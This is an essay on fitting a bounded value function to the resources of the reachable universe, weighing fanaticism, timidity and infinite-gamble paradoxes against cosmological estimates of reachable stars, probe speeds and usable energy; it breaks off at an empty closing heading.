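# Fitting a Bounded Value Function to the Resources of the Reachable Universe

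## What it means to fit a value function to the reachable universe

In ethics, a value function is a rule that gives every possible world a number for how good it is. Philosophers use these numbers to rank both certain and risky options, and the shape of the function matters especially for the risky ones. If value grows without limit as the amount of good in the world increases, a tiny chance of a vast enough outcome outweighs anything we could have for certain. This no longer follows if value has an upper bound, but then we have to decide where to set the bound. One suggestion is to use physics to estimate the most good that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever produce. Value would rise in proportion to the amount of good up to about that scale, then level off.

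*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) was a written debate among philosophers and researchers about whether preventing our extinction matters more than improving the future if we survive. On 17 March 2025, the Oxford moral philosopher William MacAskill posted a comment with a case that shows the difficulty. A very large population has very high wellbeing, and people can do almost anything they like so long as they harm nobody. War is over, science is complete, and Earth is a natural paradise again. But this society never leaves the solar system, and it ends in about five billion years, when the Sun has finished its red giant phase. MacAskill named it "Common-sense Eutopia", and later common-sense utopia.

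MacAskill compared that certainty with a gamble. A civilisation from Earth could affect roughly 10^22 stars, so an ideal society around all of them might be 10^22 times the size of common-sense utopia. The gamble offers a 1 in 10^22 chance of that society, and near-term extinction otherwise.

Many moral theories are linear in resources, which means that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. If extinction has a value of 0 and common-sense utopia a value of 1, then on a linear theory having that society around every star is worth 10^22. A 1 in 10^22 chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is worth 1, the same as having the utopia for certain. At any better odds, the gamble is worth more. The chance of a fair coin landing heads 73 times in a row is about 1 in 9.4 × 10^21, which is slightly better than 1 in 10^22. So on a linear theory, staking humanity's survival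 on 73 heads in a row is better than having the utopia for certain.

MacAskill found this "wild", and thought it the most troubling problem for classical utilitarianism. The problem doesn't require such extreme odds. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, uses a 0.001% chance of a near-best future instead. If that future is the society around every star, then under a linear theory the gamble is worth 10^17 common-sense utopias.

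People recoil partly because whoever takes the gamble will almost certainly lose. *On expected utility, part 2* describes "predictably losing" in a one-off choice as what had seemed the key problem. Yet many people would pass up saving one life for certain to take a 1% chance of saving 1,000, even though they would lose 99 times in 100. MacAskill also thought that long odds were only part of the problem. MacAskill still found it problematic to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of one 20 times the size, with extinction otherwise, though neither the odds nor the difference in size is astronomical.

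The intuition is unreliable evidence about how much size matters, though. Lukas Gloor, replying in Tremlett's symposium, pointed out that common-sense utopia appeals partly because it gives existing people continuity. The gamble would almost certainly kill them. If everyone now alive could live out their days under either option, the gamble might seem less horrifying. People are also often insensitive to scale when they say how much they would pay for a charitable programme, so they may simply be mistaken in sensing that 10^22 stars can't matter that much more than one. MacAskill notes that a linear theory of value could be combined with a rule against taking such risks. The theory would then rank the gamble higher without advising anyone to take it, though the ranking itself would still seem odd.

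### Amounts of good, and what chances of them are worth

The theories at issue are aggregative, meaning that they value a world by adding up the good and bad in its parts. Total utilitarianism, the simplest of them, adds up wellbeing, so a world of three people at levels 5, 5 and −2 (total 8) is worse than a world of four people each at level 3 (total 12). *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) uses "aggregative" more narrowly, for rules that never count one person's welfare for less just because many other people are also happy. This excludes rules on which value levels off as welfare is added. A bounded theory needs a broader sense, in which an aggregative rule may transform the sum after adding everything up.

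Without such a transformation, scale quickly dominates the valuation. Bostrom reasoned that because galaxies last for billions of years, delaying their settlement by a few years or decades loses very little value compared with never settling them. Reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

A theory is linear in resources if the most value that anyone could get from a stock of resources grows in proportion to the stock, at scales large enough for one region of the universe to be much like another. In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen objected that as a fixed group of people receives more resources, each addition will probably help them less. MacAskill agreed about present technology but doubted that this would hold for future technology, such as treatments that extend life indefinitely. He was in any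 case thinking of using twice the resources to support twice the people. Total utilitarianism is linear in resources, and MacAskill observed that average utilitarianism is roughly linear too, provided that one possible individual could keep turning resources into wellbeing at a constant rate.

Most theorists use expected value to extend a value function from outcomes to gambles. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, calculate it by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If each life saved counts as 1, saving one life for certain has an expected value of 1, while a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 10.

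That sum treats an amount of good and its utility as the same number, but the two can differ. The amount is a count of lives or utopias. The utility is the number used in the expected value calculation, and it is determined by how gambles are ranked. MacAskill defines one future as more than twice as good as another if and only if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction is better than having the second for sure. Someone who judges common-sense utopia better than the 73-heads gamble is therefore not making an arithmetic mistake. They give the society around every star less than 10^22 times the utility of the utopia, though it may hold 10^22 times as many happy lives. They can still think the larger society is better. If utility keeps rising with the amount of good, but more and more slowly, more good still ranks above less whenever both are certain, and only the ranking of gambles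 changes.

A value function is bounded if no possible world can exceed some fixed amount of value. Suppose the ceiling is 100, and a function that approaches it gives 1 life a utility of about 1, 10 lives about 9.5, 100 lives about 63, and 1,000 lives just under 100. For small numbers, the utility is close to the number of lives. Suppose the choice is between saving 10 lives for certain and a 5% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble is better if we count lives, since it saves 50 on average, but worse under the bounded function, where its expected utility is about 5, compared with 9.5 for the certain option. Raising the prize to a trillion lives wouldn't change this, because 5% of a utility capped at 100 is at most 5.

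An unbounded function has no such ceiling, even if every world has a finite value. A function can grow more and more slowly and still be unbounded. If utility were the square root of the number of lives saved, a 1% chance of saving more than 10,000 lives would still beat saving one life for certain. The threshold would be 100 lives if utility were equal to the number saved.

Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness, and they show that anyone who ranks options by expected value is reckless exactly when their value function has no upper bound. If value has no upper bound, then for any sure good there is some prize worth more than a million times as much, and a one-in-a-million chance of that prize has the higher expected value. This argument fails if value has an upper bound,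 because no prize can be worth a million times as much as a good already close to that bound.

Their own example reaches fanaticism by small steps. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then for 100 years with probability 0.999 squared, and so on, each trade multiplying the years by ten and cutting the chance by 0.1%. If value is linear in years of happy life, each trade makes the ticket 9.99 times as valuable. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has a probability below 1 in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night. Under a bounded function, the person should stop trading at some point, but there they must turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight extra risk.

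The losing outcome of a gamble can be much worse than extinction. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a later draft by MacAskill, describes "Extreme Fanaticism". Suppose one option guarantees bliss across a billion galaxies, while the other has a 0.00001% chance of some prize and otherwise fills a billion times as many galaxies with extreme suffering. Under Extreme Fanaticism, the second option is better if the prize is good enough. Total utilitarianism also implies this.

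### The proposal and its rivals

The affectable universe is everything that a signal leaving Earth now at light speed could ever reach. The cosmic endowment, E, is the total good that someone could make from all the resources in the affectable universe, measured on the linear scale. A calibrated function is a bounded function whose scale comes from an estimate of E. Below E it is nearly linear, so two settled galaxies are worth almost twice as much as one, and a 10% chance of saving ten star systems is worth almost as much as saving one for certain. It flattens beyond E, where outcomes are larger than any we could physically bring about.

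Writers have come close to this idea in passing. Mogensen remarked in Tremlett's symposium that value could level off and still leave some possible futures many orders of magnitude better than ours, if it levels off "somewhere suitably high up". The post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends bounded utility, and a commenter objected that a bound at some practical figure looks like indifference to scale, while an enormously high one is indistinguishable in practice from no bound at all. The author replied that the bound was very high, above their hopes for humanity if artificial superintelligence turns out well, but not wildly above them. A calibrated function puts the bound in roughly the same place, which means accepting that, for every outcome within our reach, it is indistinguishable in practice from an unbounded function.

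One rival view is to have no bound and accept fanaticism as a consequence of counting everyone equally at any scale. The other is a low bound based on common sense, under which common-sense utopia is already more than halfway to the bound. MacAskill thinks anyone who believes in a bound should expect it to be about that low. The three positions differ on gambles like the following, in which losing always means extinction and the alternative is one common-sense utopia for certain.

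| Gamble | No bound, linear | Calibrated function | Low bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 20 utopias | Gamble is better | Gamble is better | Utopia is better |
| 0.001% chance of an ideal society around every reachable star | Gamble is better | Gamble is better | Utopia is better |
| 1 in 10^40 chance of 10^50 utopias | Gamble is better | Utopia is better | Utopia is better |

The calibrated function differs from the linear theory only in the last row, where the prize is far larger than the affectable universe could hold. It therefore barely accommodates the intuition that MacAskill started from. With a ceiling worth 10^22 utopias, the original gamble is close to break-even, and whether it beats a guaranteed utopia depends on the exact scale. The function does rule out unlimited fanaticism, because no prize, however large, can make a chance smaller than 1 in 10^22 better than a guaranteed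 utopia. On a low bound of the kind MacAskill has in mind, the gamble needs a better than even chance of winning to be preferable to the guaranteed utopia.

Repetition, as well as physical reach, could make value level off. In *The Saturation View*, each further experience of much the same kind adds less value, though value stays close to linear until there are a great many near-copies. A universe full of varied lives could then be worth far more than an equally large one full of duplicates. A value function that depends only on the total cannot capture this difference.

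### What any version has to settle

Calibrating the function means choosing its scale, k, which sets where it flattens. Estimates of the resources we could reach and use are uncertain, so this requires deciding how far above the best estimate to go. A larger k keeps the function nearly linear over more of the reachable range, but it also justifies taking gambles at longer odds.

Anyone fitting a bounded value function must also specify what it applies to. It could apply only to the difference we make, or to the value of the whole universe, including the good and bad that our choices cannot change, which philosophers may think of as background value. This choice can determine whether the bound has any practical effect. If the function covers the whole universe and the rest of it already holds an immense amount of good, everything we do moves us only a short way along the curve, and a smooth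 curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. MacAskill argues that a bound on the value of the whole universe leaves us with a theory that is linear for all practical purposes.

One way to include bads, such as suffering, is to subtract them from the good and transform what is left. Another is to transform the two totals separately and then combine them. Suppose one world has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and a smaller world has 5 units of good and no bad. If the function has almost levelled off by 5, the first method ranks the bigger world slightly higher, since its net total is 9 rather than 5. The second method ranks the smaller world higher, because it gives the bigger world almost no credit for its extra good but counts the bad in full. A ceiling on good also does nothing about threats. In a version of the puzzle called Pascal's mugging, which *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*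 retells, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to step outside our reality and simulate an astronomical number of suffering people. A bounded value function justifies refusing to pay only if it has a lower bound as well as an upper one.

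## Why bound value at all

Aversion to the 73-heads gamble is a weak reason to bound value, because people handle tiny chances badly. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites an experiment on fingerprint evidence in which jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false positive was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. A better reason to bound value is that unbounded value functions lead to contradictions once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes.

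### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. These outcomes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each adds 1 to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. Yet the chance of winning more than 1,000 units is only 1 in 512.

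The original version paid out money, so one could reply that each extra coin matters less to someone already rich. That reply fails when the prizes are in utility. If utility has no upper bound, some outcome is always good enough to serve as the next prize, a point that Beckstead and Thomas trace back at least to Karl Menger in 1934. With a bound, the prizes stop growing. If the function from the previous section has a ceiling of 100 and the prizes are lives saved, the gamble's expected utility is about 6.8, the same as saving 7 lives for certain.

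A gamble with infinite expected utility and only finite outcomes is better than any of those outcomes. Suppose A and B are identical St Petersburg gambles on separate coins. Every possible result of B is finite, so anyone holding that result would swap it for a ticket to play A. This suggests that A is better than B, even though the two gambles are identical. The principle that fails here is what Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance, on which a prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other.

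Unbounded utility also violates continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the axiom requires that some small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, be worse than getting B for certain. Let A be the St Petersburg gamble, B one life saved and C nothing. Any nonzero chance of playing A has infinite expected utility, so no chance is small enough. Someone who wants to keep the axioms for all gambles therefore needs a bounded utility function.

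Paul Christiano's 2022 post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a contradiction without calculating any expected utilities. It needs three conditions:

- **Antisymmetry:** no option is both better and worse than another, so nothing is better than itself.
- **Unbounded utilities:** there is an endless sequence of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last. A 50–50 chance of the next prize, with nothing otherwise, is therefore better than the current prize for certain.
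- **Dominance:** if we replace every possible outcome of a lottery with something better, we get a better lottery.

Take a lottery with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of prize 1, a 1/8 chance of prize 2, and so on, and replace each outcome with a coin toss.

| Outcome | Its chance | Replacement: a fair coin toss between |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | Nothing and prize 1 |
| Prize 1 | 1/4 | Nothing and prize 2 |
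| Prize 2 | 1/8 | Nothing and prize 3 |
| Prize 3 | 1/16 | Nothing and prize 4 |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than the original. But its chance of prize 1 is half of 1/2, or 1/4, its chance of prize 2 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on, and its total chance of nothing is 1/2. The original lottery has the same chances, so it would therefore be better than itself, which antisymmetry rules out.

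The problem is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a lottery has chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on of outcomes worth −3, +9, −27, +81 and so on. If we pair the outcomes from the beginning, every pair is good on balance. The first pair, a 1/2 chance of −3 and a 1/4 chance of +9, is worth +0.75. If we instead leave the −3 on its own and pair the rest, every pair is bad. The first is now a 1/4 chance of +9 and a 1/8 chance of −27, which is worth −1.125. So depending on how we group the outcomes, we can divide the same lottery entirely into parts that are better than nothing or entirely into parts that are worse.

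The philosopher Vann McGee turned this kind of trouble into a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines the argument. A simple version uses tosses of a fair coin. On the first toss, the player gains 2 units of utility for tails or loses 1 for heads. After tails, the next bet gains 4 or loses 3, the one after that gains 8 or loses 7, and so on until heads ends the series. Each bet is favourable because the possible gain is larger than the equally likely loss. But heads on the third toss leaves the player with 2 + 4 − 7 = −1, and heads on any other toss gives the same total. Anyone who accepts every bet therefore loses 1 unit unless the coin lands tails forever, which has probability zero. The stakes have to keep doubling, so the series can't continue if utility is bounded.

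McGee accepted that the example is harmless in practice because nobody has time for infinitely many bets, but he found it hard to believe that we can be rational only because we have finitely many choices to make. Peter de Blanc proved a theorem that doesn't depend on anyone offering bets. If an agent gives at least a little probability to every computable hypothesis about the world, a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities only if it is bounded. Christiano similarly argues, informally, that anyone who thinks unbounded utilities are possible should give some probability to meeting a St Petersburg gamble one day, which gives everything they might do infinite expected utility.

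An unbounded value function can still have a finite expectation under the right beliefs. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* imagined that each planet is worth 1 unit and that the chance of the universe having exactly n planets is 1/2^n. Value then has no upper limit, but its expectation is 2. Another commenter replied that this requires a very strange prior, which penalises a universe merely for being big.

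A third commenter compared McGee's argument to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 and so on, which seems to add up to plus or minus infinity depending on how we group the terms. Mathematicians accept that some series have no sum, rather than concluding that there must be a largest integer, and a decision theorist could likewise accept that some gambles have no value. This would be a modest concession if such gambles were rare, but on de Blanc's assumptions every available action is one of them. Christiano thinks the most appealing option for someone committed to unbounded utilities is to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty.

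The argument is therefore strong, but it depends on extending dominance to infinitely many outcomes. Anyone who rejects that extension has to explain why replacing any finite number of outcomes with better ones improves a lottery, while replacing all of them may not.

### From a sure thing to a long shot

The argument from fanaticism begins with gambles that have only two outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas generalise the devil's trades, in which each ticket offers far more years of life at slightly worse odds, and show that any theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of three features:

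- **Recklessness:** as in fanaticism, a large enough prize makes any chance of it, however small, better than a sure good.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability.
- **Intransitivity:** one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

If a theory isn't timid, a large enough prize always makes up for a slight drop in probability. A finite series of gambles, each better than the one before, can therefore take the probability from 1 to any level above zero. If betterness is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure thing at the start, which makes the theory reckless. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set intransitivity aside, although they think the paradox could fairly be taken as some evidence for it.

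Besides looking foolish, recklessness lets us construct a gamble like St Petersburg, even without expected utility theory. We start with any prize, find a second prize such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, then a third such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A single gamble that offers all these chances is better than each of its outcomes. Recklessness also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession, on which any chance of an infinitely good outcome is better than any finite good for certain. They imagine that our descendants are almost sure infinite value is unattainable, and must divide their resources between building a utopia and looking for a way to attain infinite value. If infinity-obsessed, they would probably devote nearly everything to the search, and might never stop.

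A calibrated function avoids this by being timid, but Beckstead and Thomas raise several objections to timidity. The most basic is that a timid theory turns down one of the devil's trades, even though each looks like a bargain. They also argue that timidity conflicts with obvious improvements to a gamble. Take a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might rank this at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Now suppose that winning saves 10,000 lives instead, except that in 1% of wins a fault reduces this to 999. Next, raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and cut the 999 to 998. Each step multiplies the likely prize by ten and saves one fewer life in the rare case of a fault. After 1,000 steps, the gamble is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. If every step is an improvement, the final gamble must be better than the original, so the timid ranking is wrong.

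With the ceiling of 100 from the earlier example, the second step already makes things worse. Going from 10,000 lives to 100,000 adds practically nothing to utility, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving one life fewer outweighs that gain.

Critics also charge that bounded value functions require extreme caution, even at ordinary odds. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to the upper bound, and a fair coin decides whether they get that or an hour of misery. They could raise the good outcome to 10^80 years by accepting one more second of misery in the bad one. Under the bounded function, that second can matter more than the extra 70 orders of magnitude of happy life, so the person should decline.

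Timidity doesn't stop a value function from favouring long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrific past. If the past was as good as the records suggest, the world's value is already close to the ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the conspiracy theory is true, helping a few people adds much more. A bounded function may therefore favour a policy that helps a few people, and does so only if the conspiracy theory is true. More generally, a timid ranking can depend on lives in distant galaxies that nobody's choice affects.

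Calibration weakens some of these objections. If the ceiling is worth 10^22 common-sense utopias, a raffle for 1,000 lives is far from the flat part of the curve, and each of its early steps is an improvement. Problems arise only when the prizes are comparable to the cosmic endowment, as in a choice between chances of 10^30 and 10^80 utopias. This is a good practical defence but an incomplete one, because Beckstead and Thomas ask which prospects are better, including prospects nobody will ever face. A high ceiling also does not help in the conspiracy case if the universe already contains enough good to bring its value close to the ceiling.

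Another way to be timid is to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below a threshold, as some philosophers would. However, we can divide any outcome into more specific, less likely ones, so whether we ignore it depends on how finely we describe it. Beckstead and Thomas repair the view by discounting only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. But then a chance of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance of creating one life if the first chance is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold and the second is just above it. A smooth bounded function has no such abrupt cutoff, which is a reason to prefer it if we are going to be timid.

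### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks we should be fanatics. In Wilkinson's opening case, $2,000 could either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson concludes that funding the research is better, however small its chance of success, because rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it.

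One of these consequences is that bounded functions violate Wilkinson's principle of scale independence. Under this principle, if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply the value of every outcome in both lotteries by the same positive number. With the ceiling of 100, a 90% chance of saving two lives is better than saving one for certain. But if we multiply both prizes by the same number, the ranking reverses once the sure prize passes about 220 lives.

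Wilkinson finds such reversals absurd because, for a total utilitarian, an extra life adds the same value however many others there are. Total utilitarianism also gives value no natural unit, so it can't explain why the ranking should reverse at 220 rather than at 2 or 2 trillion. The argument depends on the premise that the rule for ranking gambles may use only what the totals provide. Defenders of calibration reject that premise. They hold that an amount of good and its utility can differ, and they use the cosmic endowment as a unit. Wilkinson anticipates a theory with a built-in unit but knows of no compelling independent reason for one, so defenders of calibration have to supply that reason.

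The argument that Wilkinson considers strongest involves uncertainty about the past. Suppose a safe option gives a modest good for certain, a risky one gives a tiny chance of a vast good, and the risky option is no better however vast its prize. Suppose also that adding a known amount of value to every outcome never changes a ranking. Now include the value of everything that happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which neither option affects. If our uncertainty about this value is spread widely enough over enormous goods and bads, the risky option is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. The risky option is then better by stochastic dominance, a principle hardly anyone rejects. Yet if we learned exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, we would conclude that the risky option was no better, whatever we had learned. It seems irrational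 to hold a view that we know further research would overturn.

This argument relies on a reflection principle: if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned about some question, it is no better now. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism. If fanaticism is true, some gambles, like St Petersburg, are better than each of their own outcomes. If two such gambles use separate coins and the second has slightly larger prizes, the second is better by stochastic dominance. But each possible outcome of the second gamble is no better than playing the first, so by reflection the second is not better. Wilkinson's premises contradict one another, so they can't establish fanaticism.

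Russell finds a similar problem with Beckstead and Thomas's complaint that timid rankings depend on distant galaxies. The natural principle behind the complaint is separability, which says that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Suppose only the number of happy lives matters, and let W be a lottery that creates 2, 4, 8 or more people with the St Petersburg chances. Lotteries X and Y have the same chances as W, but each prize is one person smaller, so by stochastic dominance W is better than either. A separate coin flip decides which of X and Y creates a single person, and the other creates one person fewer than twice W's number. Together, X and Y always create exactly twice as many people as W. By separability, running W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than running X here and Y there, even though both options are certain to create the same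 number of people. So separability can't hold for every gamble if stochastic dominance does.

Russell shows that fanatics can still derive their view from weaker principles: separability restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes, stochastic dominance, and the assumption that enough good in one place can make up for a loss elsewhere. But it's hard to see why distant people should be irrelevant when a gamble has a trillion possible outcomes and relevant when it has infinitely many. Unrestricted reflection, combined with the other standard axioms, leads to expected utility theory with a bounded utility function. But a bounded function of the total good violates the rule that adding a known amount of value to every outcome never changes a ranking. Applying separate bounded functions to different regions and adding up the results preserves that rule, but then gains in one region may be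 unable to make up for a large loss in another. Russell calls all the consistent views strange and thinks it's too early to be confident in any of them.

### Whether physics makes a bound unnecessary

These problems might not matter if the universe can't supply unlimited prizes. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the upper limit of value?*, argue that our decisions can affect only a finite amount of value, unless we are wrong about physics in fairly fundamental ways. If the world economy grew at 2% a year, it would be 10^860 times its present size in 100,000 years. But nothing travels faster than light, so the volume we can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces it. More generally, a limited region with limited energy can hold only a finite amount of information, and therefore only finitely many different arrangements of matter. If these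 were the only possible outcomes, any value function over them would have a highest value. Nobody could offer a real St Petersburg gamble, and the stakes would be limited even under a linear value function.

Even so, a finite limit can be very high. The gamble on an ideal society around 10^22 stars is possible under known physics, so the case that troubled MacAskill is still a problem for a linear theory despite physical limits.

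We also can't rely on physics to rule out larger stakes, because we can't be certain of it. Sandberg and Manheim themselves think it reasonable to give a "very small but non-zero" probability to laws that allow infinities. If value is unbounded, a probability that small can still dominate our decisions. Suppose we give one chance in a trillion to a physics under which our descendants could build 10^50 utopias instead of 10^22. On a linear theory, that possibility is worth 10^38 utopias in expectation, or 10^16 times as much as the whole future we think possible. Our plans would then depend almost entirely on theories we believe are false. With a ceiling worth 10^22 utopias, the same possibility can add at most a trillionth of the ceiling.

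Sandberg and Manheim reply, among other things, that new physics has tended to impose limits rather than remove them. Relativity, for example, permits fewer kinds of motion than classical mechanics did. This is a reason to lower our credence in unlimited value, though not to zero.

They also propose a minimum probability, and suggest ignoring any outcome so improbable that no possible evidence could convince us of it. Suppose Robert turns down a guaranteed dollar for a 1 in 10^100 chance of $100 billion. A bank statement showing the money could be forged or mistaken, and so could anything else he might realistically see. Choosing the gamble seems absurd because he could never gather enough evidence to believe he had won. But their generous limit on evidence is the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, which has more than 10^122 digits, so the rule wouldn't come close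 to excluding a one in a trillion chance. The limit also comes from current physics, so we can't use it to determine how much evidence would be available if current physics were wrong.

Their remaining reply is that we need not be risk-neutral here. People often justify maximising expected value on the grounds that gains and losses even out over many gambles, but which laws of physics hold is a single question with a single answer. That may be right, but it gives up the combination of unbounded value and expected value reasoning that physical limits were supposed to make safe. Any caution that stops every chance of unlimited value, however small, from dominating has to be a form of timidity. Bounding the value function achieves this openly, and it still works if the physics turns out to be wrong.

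### Why any ceiling would do

None of these arguments depends on how high the ceiling is. Christiano's proof requires an endless sequence of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last. A ceiling of any height, whether ten utopias or 10^1,000, makes such a sequence impossible. It also limits how many times McGee's stakes can double. De Blanc's theorem distinguishes only between bounded and unbounded functions.

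Avoiding fanaticism is just as easy, because under any finite ceiling some odds are too long for any prize to justify the bet. But if the ceiling is worth 10^100 utopias, a 1 in 10^99 chance of a large enough prize is still better than a guaranteed utopia. Anyone who objected to betting on 73 heads would want a much lower ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas's charges are more serious for a lower ceiling, though, since it means turning down large gains at more ordinary scales. Someone could weigh these considerations and set the ceiling at two utopias, 10^22 or 10^100 without contradicting any of the proofs. We need another kind of reason to choose between them, and the calibrated function is an attempt to find one in how much of the universe we could reach and use.

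## How much of the universe could be reached and used

Light leaving Earth today could travel forever and still pass only a finite number of galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) explains that the space between distant galaxies is expanding. In the standard model of cosmology, this expansion keeps speeding up, until large distances double about every 12 billion years. Gravity holds our own small group of galaxies together, but everything outside it recedes faster and faster.

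Ord measures reach in comoving distance, which factors out the expansion of the universe by using today's scale, so distant galaxies stay roughly the same distance apart. Light travels through space at a constant speed, but each comoving light year corresponds to more and more space as the universe expands, so light covers less comoving distance every year. The total distance a beam sent today will ever cover approaches 16.5 billion light years, which is the radius of the affectable universe. We can see out to 46.4 billion light years because light from those regions set out when they were far closer to us. We could never affect more than 5% of the galaxies we can now observe.

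Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The upper end of that range looks too high. Ord takes the average star to have half the Sun's mass, so 10^23 stars would weigh 10^53 kg, which is also his figure for all the mass and energy in the affectable universe, most of it dark energy. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) lists how much mass of each kind lies within various distances. Scaling these figures up to Ord's radius gives 3.6 × 10^50 kg of stars and stellar remnants, or about 4 × 10^20 stars. So 10^21 is a safer round number than the 10^22 in MacAskill's gamble. Counting by mass also avoids a problem with counting galaxies. Ord notes that surveys may have missed many small, faint ones, and finding them would raise the number of galaxies but make the average one smaller.

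### Leaving late and travelling slowly

The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about a light year every year, putting three more galaxies permanently out of reach. This reduces the volume by only one part in 5 billion, so Ord calculates that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved our chance of surviving until launch by one part in 5 billion. A delay of 50 million years would shrink the volume by 1%, a billion years by about 20%, and 10 billion years by about 80%. In roughly 150 billion years even the nearest neighbouring group will be out of reach, leaving our descendants with only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group.

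Speed matters much more. In present-day distances, a craft that keeps up a tenth of light speed can travel only a tenth as far as light. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, it can reach only a thousandth of the matter. Below about 0.2% of light speed, a craft might not escape the Milky Way.

The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes, so a craft needs further propulsion to hold its speed. Ord assumes either continuous thrust or a series of shorter trips, each with a fresh launch. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, assume that probes coast all the way to their targets. The table shows results from Ord's rule for travel at a steady speed and Armstrong and Sandberg's results for coasting, with distances in billions of light years.

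| Speed, as a share of light speed | Steady: distance | Steady: galaxies | Coasting: distance | Coasting: galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 20 million | – | – |
| 50% | 8.3 | 2.5 billion | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | 13.2 | 10 billion | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | 16.3 | 19 billion | 13.3 | 4.1 billion |

At half of light speed, the two counts differ by a factor of about 20. Coasting halves the distance, which accounts for a factor of 8, and most of the rest is because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. At 99% of light speed, the counts differ by less than a factor of 5.

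Armstrong and Sandberg think such speeds are feasible because the cargo could be tiny. The smallest acorns weigh a gram, and each can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. They assume a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid, copy itself and build whatever else it needs. Launchers at home can provide the initial push, but each probe's speed is limited because it has to carry its own means of stopping. A fission-powered probe of 35 tonnes could bring the machine to rest from half of light speed. A 15-tonne fusion probe could do so from 80%, and a 5 kg antimatter probe from 99%. Launching probes at every galaxy within range would take the Sun's output for six hours at most, collected by a swarm of mirrors that machines build from the planet Mercury. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would take up to 11,400 years, which is still very short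 on a cosmic scale.

So energy is unlikely to be the obstacle. The machine itself is more doubtful, because nobody has built one and it must still work after millions or billions of years in space. The fission design also assumes that an engine can extract 90% of the energy theoretically available from its fuel, which Armstrong and Sandberg concede may be their least conservative assumption. If engines can't do this and no better design is found, the top speed drops, and the reachable volume falls with the cube of the speed.

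Ord calculates that travellers who get close to light speed could reach half of the accessible galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. Stars will still be forming then, and the smallest ones burn for trillions of years.

### From matter to energy

Most of what lies within reach may be useless. Dark energy makes up 69% of the total, and nobody knows how to extract anything from it. If we could, it would dwarf every other source, because the amount of it grows as space expands. Of the matter, 98% is either dark matter, which we barely know how to interact with, or plasma spread so thinly between the galaxies that collecting it may be impossible.

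Matter falling into black holes could supply far more energy than starlight. A star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light over its whole life. Matter spiraling into a black hole forms a disk that radiates 5.7% of the matter's mass as light, roughly 80 times what stars get from the same mass. This would also work with gas that never formed stars. In Sandberg and colleagues' list, ordinary matter of all kinds outweighs stars by about 18 to 1, so feeding all of it to black holes would release some 1,500 times as much energy as the stars ever will, provided that someone could gather the gas. The starlight wasted before we arrive would be insignificant by comparison.

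### From energy to lives

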